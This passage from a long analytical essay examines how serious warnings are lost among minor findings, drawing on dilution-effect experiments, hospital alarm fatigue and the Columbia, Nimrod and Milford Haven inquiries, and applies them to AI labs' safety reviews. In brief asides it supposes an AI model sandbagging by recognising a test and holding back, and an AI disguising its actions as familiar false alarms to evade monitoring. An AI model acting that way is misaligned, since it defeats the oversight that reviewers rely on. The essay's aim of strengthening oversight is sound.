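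After two white beads, the odds for box A are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 percent. A white bead and a red bead cancel out, so the probability should stay at 84 percent however many such pairs follow. The participants' average estimate was 69.3 percent after the two white beads, 64.0 percent after one white-red pair and 60.6 percent after another. Their estimates were too low from the start, and evidence that favoured neither box made them less accurate.

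Safety reports usually mix serious findings with minor but relevant ones, as drug advertisements in the United States do with side effects. The researchers Sivanathan and Kakkar ran six experiments on such advertisements with 3,059 Americans, including one in which participants heard a commercial for the drug Cymbalta. People judged the side effects less severe overall when a list included both serious ones, such as stroke, and minor ones, such as dry mouth, than when it included only the serious ones. If they had added up the harms, they would have judged the longer list more severe. But participants were rating overall severity, which some may have taken to mean the severity of the typical side effect. When an executive asks how risky an AI model is overall, people may likewise take the question to be about the typical risk.

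Irrelevant evidence also affects professionals' judgements. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen et al. (2017) found that it diluted auditors' judgements of fraud risk. The effect was significantly smaller when the auditors answered with a frequency, such as a number of companies out of 100, instead of a probability. McHugh and Igou extended the finding to judgements of moral character in *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025).

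However, a large study failed to reproduce the basic dilution effect. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict students' grades from relevant facts alone or from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant facts. They had registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after they see the data. Grade prediction is one of the standard tasks in this field, so the result is a serious reason to doubt that dilution is a general rule.

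In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue from two experiments that irrelevant facts change how well a person fits a stereotype. A fact that is untypical of heavy studiers makes Tom seem less like one, whereas a typical fact can have no effect or even strengthen the prediction. This explanation suits descriptions of people better than lists of test scores, though a model's safe behavior in most tests might make a dangerous result seem untypical of it.

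*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* offers a different explanation. People usually assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so they try to use whatever they hear. This fits safety reports rather well, since readers may assume that every page of a lab's report bears on the decision. Accountability does not necessarily protect them, because people who expect to justify a judgement may try even harder to use all the information. In *Separating the wheat from the chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) found in three experiments with 259 people that dilution disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items themselves.

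Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, question whether people combine evidence badly. They showed participants simple visual stimuli and asked how strongly the evidence favoured one possibility over another. This let them check individual judgements as well as the difference between them. They attribute the dilution effect to what people infer from the evidence, not to irrelevant items weakening relevant ones.

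Research on dilution supports the idea that warnings disappear when people pool or average results. It also raises the possibility that readers average results mentally, even when a report lists each one separately. The evidence for this is weaker than that for false alarms or rare targets because of the failed replication. The drug-advertisement experiments are the most relevant to AI labs because they mixed serious findings with minor ones.

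### Experts with more time, higher stakes and colleagues

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and mistakes had only minor consequences for the participants. Safety reviewers at an AI lab may spend weeks on a model, know the subject well and be able to rerun a test that looks odd. Unlike the students in these experiments, they may also be able to ask a colleague to look at the logs. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of *q*, the chance that a decisive result changes a lab's decision.

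Higher stakes probably help people find rare targets, but they may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. The rewards in such an experiment are tiny compared with the harm a dangerous model could do, but lab reviewers also have incentives to finish on time.

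Experiments on adding a second searcher have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including one in which two people searched together but detected rare targets no better. Becker and colleagues cite another experiment in which a second searcher did reduce the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting known test cases into the work did no better than having two people screen each image.

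A second reviewer adds less if the same dull run of harmless results makes both reviewers inattentive, or if each relaxes because the other is checking. The experiments on pairs measured how many targets people found and were not designed to separate these causes, so they provide little evidence about reviewers relying on one another.

These experiments also don't cover cases where someone understands a finding but doesn't report it to their superiors. The participants had no manager who wanted a product released, and they reported what they saw directly to the experimenter.

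## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security teams

Intensive care nurses work all day under conditions much like those of the false-alarm experiments, but they have years of training and their patients can die. Bedside monitors track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Researchers have counted these alarms, filmed nurses responding to them, and logged how doctors respond to on-screen warnings. The results leave little doubt that most alarms need no action, but it is much less clear whether the useless alarms make staff miss the important ones.

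### What counts as alarm fatigue

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) blames alarm fatigue on clinically irrelevant alarms as well as false ones. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) calls an alarm valid if it correctly reports the patient's state, and actionable only if it also leads, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. A brief, harmless dip in oxygen can therefore set off a valid alarm that needs no action. An AI test does something similar when it correctly detects that a model broke a minor rule.

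The simplest way to measure alarm fatigue is to ask nurses about it. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 400 Polish nurses using 13 questions, with scores from 8 to 44. The average was 25.8, and 23 percent of the nurses said that repeated alarms usually or always made them indifferent. Much of the field still relies on such answers. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, and most of its findings about missed alarms are self-reported by nurses.

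Hospital staff's answers about alarm fatigue can be hard to interpret. In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015), 37 of the 39 nurses surveyed in a heart and transplant unit agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent, and 19 agreed that nearly all alarms required action. At least 17 must have agreed with both statements, possibly because some counted silencing an alarm as an action. Low reported fatigue also doesn't always mean that alerts work well. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee said that the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them, and so felt no fatigue.

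Response times are more objective, but a slow response is sometimes the right one. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, compared a questionnaire with video from a Dutch unit for newborns. Most of the nurses considered critical alarms relevant, but when they were out of the room, they came in within 90 seconds for only 26 percent of these alarms. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, so it was usually over before anyone could arrive. The nurses checked their handheld devices and considered the baby's history before deciding whether to go, and they responded faster to babies whose condition was unstable.

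Harm to patients is the most important measure, but it is the hardest to use because deaths from missed alarms are rare and investigators often can't tell whether a faster response would have saved the patient.

### How many alarms need action

Sowan and colleagues cite a range of 86 to 99.5 percent for the share of monitor alarms that are false. A broader review, *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), found that 64 to more than 99 percent of alarms needed no action. The share that did need action was highest in ordinary adult wards, though the studies differed in what they counted as needing action.

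In one of the most complete counts, Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warned of abnormal heart rhythms, and judged 88.8 percent false. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45 percent of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others were false too.

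Some kinds of alarm were much more reliable than others. About 32 percent of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly heart rhythm, were false, compared with 97 percent of those for an abnormally slow rhythm. As in the 40-gate example, a nurse can judge much better whether an alarm is real if they know which kind sounded.

The monitors also gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of these alarms marked a true episode of 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They came from six patients, five of whom died, though three of those five had asked not to be resuscitated. A nurse who ignored all of the alarms would have been right more than 99 percent of the time but would have missed these 12 episodes.

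### Whether useless alarms slow nurses down

Bonafide and colleagues tested this with 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long a nurse took to reach or look in on the patient. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. Their statistical model gave the following response times:

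| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would other things. A nurse may be busy with one child while another child's monitor keeps sounding. An experienced nurse may recognise that a particular child sets off alarms by kicking off a sensor. The alarms in the study all came from the same patient, so a slower response may reflect accurate knowledge of that patient rather than a general loss of attention. The study was too small to adjust for workload, experience or severity of illness.

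The same group then ran a larger study that did account for such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action. The number of useless alarms in the previous two hours was no longer linked to response time.

Nurses' response times did vary with other factors. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient's earlier alarms had required intervention and 10.7 minutes otherwise. Nurses with less than a year of experience took 4.4 minutes, half as long as more experienced nurses.

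The difference in experience could reflect alarm fatigue that builds up over months, which a two-hour window would miss. It could also mean that experienced nurses are better at telling which alarms can wait. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that nurses reached the patient in under a minute on average when the alarm needed action, so they seem to have been good at picking out the important alarms. But an average over at most 50 alarms could hide one that a nurse answered far too late.

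The 2016 review found only one other study that compared alarm numbers with response times. In that study, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The share of false alarms made no difference. This suggests that workload slowed the nurses, rather than distrust of the alarms, because distrust should have slowed them most where false alarms were common.

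Severity labels may protect the most urgent alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) examined 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically acknowledged the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 50 alarms an hour added less than half a second for the most severe alarms and about 10 seconds for the others. Part of the gap comes from the equipment, because staff had to acknowledge severe alarms at the bedside, while the others went quiet if the reading returned to normal.

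### Warnings on a doctor's screen

Doctors also receive written warnings when they open a patient's record or prescribe a drug. These resemble the results in a safety report more closely than a monitor's beeps do. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders, for things like vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. These went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York.

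For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, they were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. That is a large effect, but they did not necessarily act on far fewer reminders overall. Going from three reminders to four, at 70 percent of the earlier acceptance rate, cuts the number accepted by about 7 percent (4 × 0.7 = 2.8, compared with 3). Clinicians may have had time for only a certain number of reminders per visit. If so, the important question is whether they chose the most important ones, which the data cannot show.

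The 30 percent figure also comes from comparing different clinicians. Those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients, for whom routine advice was less suitable. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the average number of illnesses among each clinician's patients, but they had no record of how rushed a visit was or whether clinicians were right to reject a reminder.

They also tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is that people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. The other is that people struggle to pick out what matters when they receive too much at once. If the first were right, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and fall. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern, and it was for flu vaccination, which patients are more likely to have had already as the season goes on. The results fit the second explanation better, but clinicians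 with the most patients or visits were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone did not explain alert fatigue.

Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Acceptance was 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians rejected 88 percent of later repeats if they had rejected the first reminder, and 52 percent if they had accepted it. Some of these rejections are reasonable, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it in June.

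Clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of the drug alerts. In other studies, they overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts, often for good reasons. A review of those studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. A study cited by Ancker and colleagues is more telling. Experts judged whether overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

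### The count of 566 deaths

Articles on alarm fatigue often mention 566 deaths. This is the number of alarm-related deaths reported to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database on medical devices between January 2005 and June 2010, or about 100 a year. The figure appears in a 2013 alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The Joint Commission (2013) press release about the alert describes the reporting period as four years, although the dates cover five and a half.

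The term "alarm-related" covers much more than alarm fatigue. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and did not turn them back on, a mistake that can happen without alarm fatigue. By contrast, federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue for a widely reported death in 2010, because nurses on the unit could not recall hearing repeated alarms for a slow heart rate.

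The total also varies by source. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, gives 216 deaths for the same period, based on manufacturers' reports to the FDA. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) describes a search of Pennsylvania's reports for deaths, using words such as "alarm" and "monitor". The search found 187 reports, but ECRI counts 35 deaths in the state that involved alarm problems.

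The Joint Commission notes that experts consider 566 an undercount, which is plausible because hospitals don't report every death and may not realise that an alarm played a part. But as a count of deaths from alarm fatigue, the figure could be too high or too low. It is good evidence that people die when alarm systems fail, but we can't reliably infer from it how often the number of alarms is to blame.

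### Security teams and the monitoring of AI tests

A company's security team responds to alarms much as nurses on a ward do. Software raises an alert when, for example, a program contacts an unfamiliar server, and an analyst investigates the alert or closes it. AI labs monitor their test runs in much the same way, with a stream of mostly harmless flags.

Several findings from hospitals should apply to safety testing at AI labs. A single broken test environment could produce a large share of a lab's flags, as one patient in San Francisco did with hospital alarms. Staff will probably respond faster to flags marked severe and to flags from a model that recently caused real trouble. The number of test runs each person watches may matter more than how many false alarms they have just seen.

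Other findings may not carry over. A nurse who wrongly ignores an alarm often finds out within minutes, and this feedback may be how nurses learn which alarms matter. An intrusion can go unnoticed for months, so a security analyst may never learn that closing an alert was a mistake. An intruder or a capable AI model might also choose actions that look like a familiar false alarm, whereas an illness doesn't try to avoid detection. However, a computer log remains available after the alert ends.

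Response time would also be a poor measure of how well a lab handles its flags. By the standards of the hospital studies, OpenAI's on-call staff responded to the alert that preceded the Hugging Face breach. If anything went wrong, it was their judgement that the test could continue.

The share of alerts that people dismiss is no better a measure of fatigue. AI coding agents, which write and run software for a user, often ask permission before running a command or deleting a file. A user who approves nearly every request may have stopped reading them, or may have an agent whose requests are nearly always sensible. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to measure how often users refuse requests they should refuse.

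### Release reviews as case conferences

A release review is more like a hospital case conference, where clinicians discuss a patient's results that have already been gathered, than like alarm monitoring. The reviewers read dozens of findings once, with time to ask questions, and a ten-minute delay is harmless. The studies of response times therefore have little relevance to these reviews.

The studies of written alerts are more relevant. They suggest that reviewers are more likely to miss a serious finding when it arrives alongside many minor ones, even if they have not grown tired of warnings in general. The 30 percent figure should not be applied to safety reports, because a doctor handling pop-up reminders during a short visit works under very different conditions from a committee discussing a report.

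Timing may matter too. In the interviews about alert fatigue, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. A safety group that meets to decide whether a model has crossed a biology threshold might dismiss a cybersecurity finding in an appendix just as quickly.

Repeated findings could be a particular problem for labs that release new models every few weeks. Suppose reviewers accept a weakness in one model because it is too unreliable to be dangerous, and the same weakness appears in the next three. By the fourth review, it looks like an issue they have already settled, even if the model now succeeds in 30 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent.

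## Accident inquiries: warnings lost among alarms, slides and safety cases

Over two decades, pieces of foam kept hitting the space shuttle during launch. Because the shuttle kept landing safely, by 2003 most NASA managers thought of foam as a repair problem, though they had not established that it was safe. That year, a piece of foam destroyed *Columbia*. Official investigators have closely reconstructed that accident, the 1994 explosion at Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. In all three cases, people had information that could have prevented the accident, but they had it alongside a great deal of other material. How much the other material contributed to the accident varies from case to case.

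### Milford Haven: too many alarms at once

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the refinery. Staff kept part of the refinery running while they tried to restore normal operation, and about five hours later the plant exploded. They had been pumping liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system towards the flare, a chimney that burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour.

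The warning at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven was that liquid was going into a vessel and none was coming out. The control-room operators had instruments that could have shown them this, but *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several things that hindered them. The control system showed a shut valve as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators had to piece it together from separate displays. The number of alarms during the emergency also made their response less effective.

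The operators had more alarms than they could think about in the time available. This was a different problem from alarm fatigue. When a storm upsets several connected units, many of the alarms that follow are correct, and the operators had no particular reason to distrust them. The accident later influenced standards for how many alarms a control room should produce.

But fewer alarms would not have opened the valve or corrected the false reading. The regulator also blames poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. If the default had been to shut down whenever the operators could not explain what the plant was doing, they would not have needed to find the right alarm.

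### Columbia: a danger that became routine

On January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. The shuttle stayed in orbit for two weeks, then broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a lightly pressed thumbnail left a mark. NASA's original specifications did not allow the shuttle's tank to shed foam, but it did so on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Staff came to call foam strikes "in-family", meaning a problem they had seen before and believed they understood.

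If NASA managers classified an event as an In-Flight Anomaly, someone had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. When a piece broke off there in 1983, managers opened an anomaly and closed it after repairing the heat shield, but there is no record that anyone corrected the cause. After another loss in 1992, two offices closed their anomalies for quite different reasons, allowing the next launch. One called the damage an accepted risk, while the other stated that foam loss was not a safety issue.

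In October 2002, two shuttle flights before *Columbia*'s last, the ramp shed foam again. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, but this time managers declined. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause by December 5, then postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. The board thought managers might have taken the strike on *Columbia* more seriously if they had classified the October strike as a greater threat.

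The earlier landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. NASA knew of four previous losses of foam from this ramp, none of which had destroyed a shuttle. But even if each loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of four harmless losses in a row would be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so the record could not rule out even a very high risk. Other foam strikes were far more common, but most involved much smaller pieces.

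During the flight, the Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers, studied the strike and wanted pictures of the wing, but managers refused to ask for them. Spaceflight Now describes emails from the first days in which technical managers and engineers shared early opinions about how well the wing's leading edge would withstand foam. These exchanges may have encouraged the view that there was nothing to worry about. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme's leaders had decided the strike was a maintenance matter long before anyone began an analysis. They spent at least as much time checking that the request for pictures had followed the proper channels as asking why engineers wanted them. The team had little direct contact with mission managers, which the board considered the most compelling reason for the poor communication.

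The engineers presented their analysis in slides, one with a title indicating that test data gave a conservative estimate of the damage to the heat-shield tiles. In a subordinate bullet point near the bottom, they noted that the foam was far outside the range of the tests, at 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3. That 640-fold difference was a reason to disregard the title. The board printed the slide with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, observed that the board's members "clearly had enough of PP [PowerPoint] from NASA".

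The slide's effect is hard to judge. The managers had largely made up their minds by the time they saw it, and it was about tiles, whereas the foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge. A clearer slide would have helped mainly by giving a doubtful manager a reason to ask for pictures. With pictures, a rescue or repair might have been possible, though the managers had assumed, without studying the question, that nothing could be done.

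The board did criticise the volume of NASA's safety work. It said detailed processes had produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus", and warned that adding protective layers is not always the best choice. One NASA list put 4,222 of its 5,396 hazards (78 percent) in a critical category, so the category would do little to help a manager decide which to read first.

But the board also faulted NASA for having too few checks of the right kind. The shuttle programme had cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half, and its safety reviewers depended on it for funding. The board preferred the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where problems reach decision-makers by more than one route and leaders must critically examine a proposal if nobody else objects to it. It also praised the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Those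 rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The two groups presumably differed in other ways, so the extra check may not account for the whole gap. Still, this is evidence that adding a check can help when the people running it have their own expertise and no stake in the schedule.

### Nimrod: a fatal hazard marked "tolerable"

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and reached a very hot pipe, the cross-feed duct, in the lower fuselage. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

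The plane had a safety case, which is supposed to catch hazards like this one. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The file listed the danger of a fire at the duct as Hazard H73. The review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how it was handled. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At the handover meetings, BAE staff gave the impression that they had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated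 H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of the reports. According to Army Technology, the head of the ministry's team told the inquest that an explosion in that part of the plane had been graded "improbable".

Three organisations therefore handled the safety case, and none of them properly assessed the hazard that mattered. The ministry's team trusted the manufacturer, and an outside adviser's signature made the safety case look independently checked. This shows reviewers relying on one another much more clearly than the experiments with pairs of searchers do.

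Haddon-Cave placed most weight on an assumption shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Anyone who believed this could treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. People held to the assumption despite other warnings. In 1998 a review team warned that the fleet had too few staff and too much to do. The warning was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in a note of a meeting two months later, according to the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* in Haddon-Cave's review. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

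The same chapter gives a reason for this inattention. From 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years while going through repeated reorganisations. The officers running the Nimrod team spent their time on savings and gave the safety case less attention than it needed. An organisation under that pressure could probably have mishandled a much shorter safety case.

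### What Haddon-Cave disliked about safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond the Nimrod. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Several of the dozen faults he listed concern bulk. The documents were too long, repetitive and obscurely worded, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. They cost too much for the risks they dealt with. They also gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, so readers couldn't see which mattered most.

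Safety case authors also tried to show that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, so they found what they expected. Many wrote only to comply with the rules, following the same mechanical format each time. For older aircraft, they collected decades-old design documents and ignored wear and age. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was any good.

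The remaining faults concern who wrote the documents and who used them. The ministry routinely gave the work to outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, while the crews and engineers who knew it best had little or no say. Once finished, such documents went unused. At the Nimrod's home base, very few people knew that its safety case existed.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Each aircraft would have one concise case throughout its life, backed by a single register of risks. The armed forces would write the case themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the plane. It should be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". That December, Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of the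 review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

Similar complaints were already familiar in the railway industry. After the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, the judge Lord Cullen wrote that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. He thought a safety case need only identify the methods used and say where to find the details. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages and says very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. It calls the nuclear site Sellafield a better model, because staff there present the supporting evidence at three levels of detail for three audiences.

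### The practitioners' reply

People who write safety cases for a living generally accept that the Nimrod's was dreadful but deny that it discredits the method. Haddon-Cave agrees, calling safety cases "invaluable" when properly used.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more fundamental objection. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Wilkinson reviewed her paper for the US Chemical Safety Board and replied that it gave too much space to the Nimrod and did not show that safety cases fail as a regulatory tool. He conceded that it contained useful reminders of the limitations of safety cases, and that she had not been trying to show that they were useless.

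The argument for safety cases is that a well-built one exposes weak links. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* criticizes conventional safety cases for leaving assumptions unstated and making it hard to see how their parts depend on one another. It proposes Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with a main claim at the top, supporting claims underneath, and evidence at the bottom.

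Such a diagram for the Nimrod might have the main claim "the aircraft is acceptably safe". That would rest on the claim "every identified hazard is under control", which would rest on a separate claim for each hazard. The claim for H73 would have had no evidence below it. That one gap would break the argument even if all the other hazards were closed, because the argument needs every hazard to be under control. If progress were averaged instead, a file with 60 percent of its hazards closed would look more than half finished.

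Diagrams can hide gaps too. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. He also commended a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer who has done much to develop the notation used in these diagrams. One trap is a box claiming that all hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to a hazard log that shows a less straightforward picture. Another is a shortage of people skilled enough to challenge the argument.

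Neither side has much direct evidence. *Safety Cases*, whose subtitle warns of "an impending crisis", asks what research could show whether the method meets its users' needs, in which circumstances and at what cost. A fair test would compare similar systems with and without safety cases, or with long and short ones, which even a thorough investigation of a single disaster can't do.

### Writing down reasons for doubt

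One response to Leveson's objection is to make authors record defeaters in their safety cases, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. The idea comes from philosophy, and engineers usually distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even though both may be true.

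The invented lab's model broke into a practice server in three of 200 runs. Suppose the lab's safety case cites this 1.5 percent success rate as evidence that the model cannot take over a well-defended network.

- Rebutting: the model did take over a server, three times.
- Undermining: some of the 197 failures may have come from a broken test environment.
- Undercutting: a low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

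Whoever writes the safety case then has to answer each defeater with evidence, narrow the claim, or state openly that they are accepting the doubt. The three runs, previously one line on page 41, are now attached to the claim they cast doubt on, and an executive who approves the claim can see that nobody has answered them.

Researchers have begun to apply this to AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They found it difficult to quantify how confident a reader should be, but the attempt improved the argument. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and ways to communicate confidence to executives. The order matters because a decisive defeater can be missed in a long list as easily as a decisive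 test result can.

Defeaters would have been of limited use to the Nimrod team. Hazard H73 was already a recorded reason for doubt, but people who believed the plane was safe anyway left the hazard open, then rated it tolerable. The method works better if someone other than the safety case's author writes the defeaters and has the authority to keep them open.

### How much of this was volume?

A rough way to separate the causes is to imagine each accident without the surplus material. At Milford Haven, operators with a tenth as many alarms and one good overview screen would have had a much better chance of noticing that the vessel was full. The volume of information explains more there than in the other two cases, although the false valve reading and the decision to keep running also mattered.

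Removing the surplus would have helped less with *Columbia*. The engineers had already identified the foam strike as important, but they struggled to persuade managers who outranked them and regarded foam as routine. Years of strikes without a disaster had worked much like a series of false alarms. The accident supports the worries that people discount repeated warnings and that warnings don't travel up a hierarchy, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of having too much to read.

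A shorter Nimrod safety case would have been harder to sign without reading, and hazard H73 would have been easier to find. But anyone at the handover could have asked what share of the hazards was still open, and the answer was 40 percent. Nobody asked, because they assumed the plane was safe. Reviewers at an AI lab would make the same mistake if they assumed a model was safe because its predecessors had caused no trouble, and cutting their report from 300 pages to 30 would not change that assumption.

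### Warnings look clearer afterwards

All of these accounts come from people who knew the outcome. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why Japan's 1941 attack surprised the United States. American codebreakers had read a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, which now seems an unmistakable warning. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and analysts had many other messages pointing to attacks elsewhere or to none. Wohlstetter called the useful messages signals and the rest noise, and argued that a signal becomes clear only after the event, when we know which messages to ignore.

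Her account supports the idea that volume hides warnings, since she thought the Americans' problem was too much irrelevant material rather than too little relevant material. It is also a reason to distrust anyone who says a particular warning was obvious.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this distortion, which psychologists call hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people a description of a little-known historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of the outcomes had happened, and varied which one. People rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told that it happened, whether or not this was true. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant. In further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated how much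 they would have foreseen without that knowledge, and how much others had foreseen.

The objection does weaken some of the evidence. We know which readings at Milford Haven deserved attention only because of the explosion, and the bullet point about untested foam stands out because we know to look for it. The *Columbia* board acknowledged that it was describing NASA's blind spots "in hindsight".

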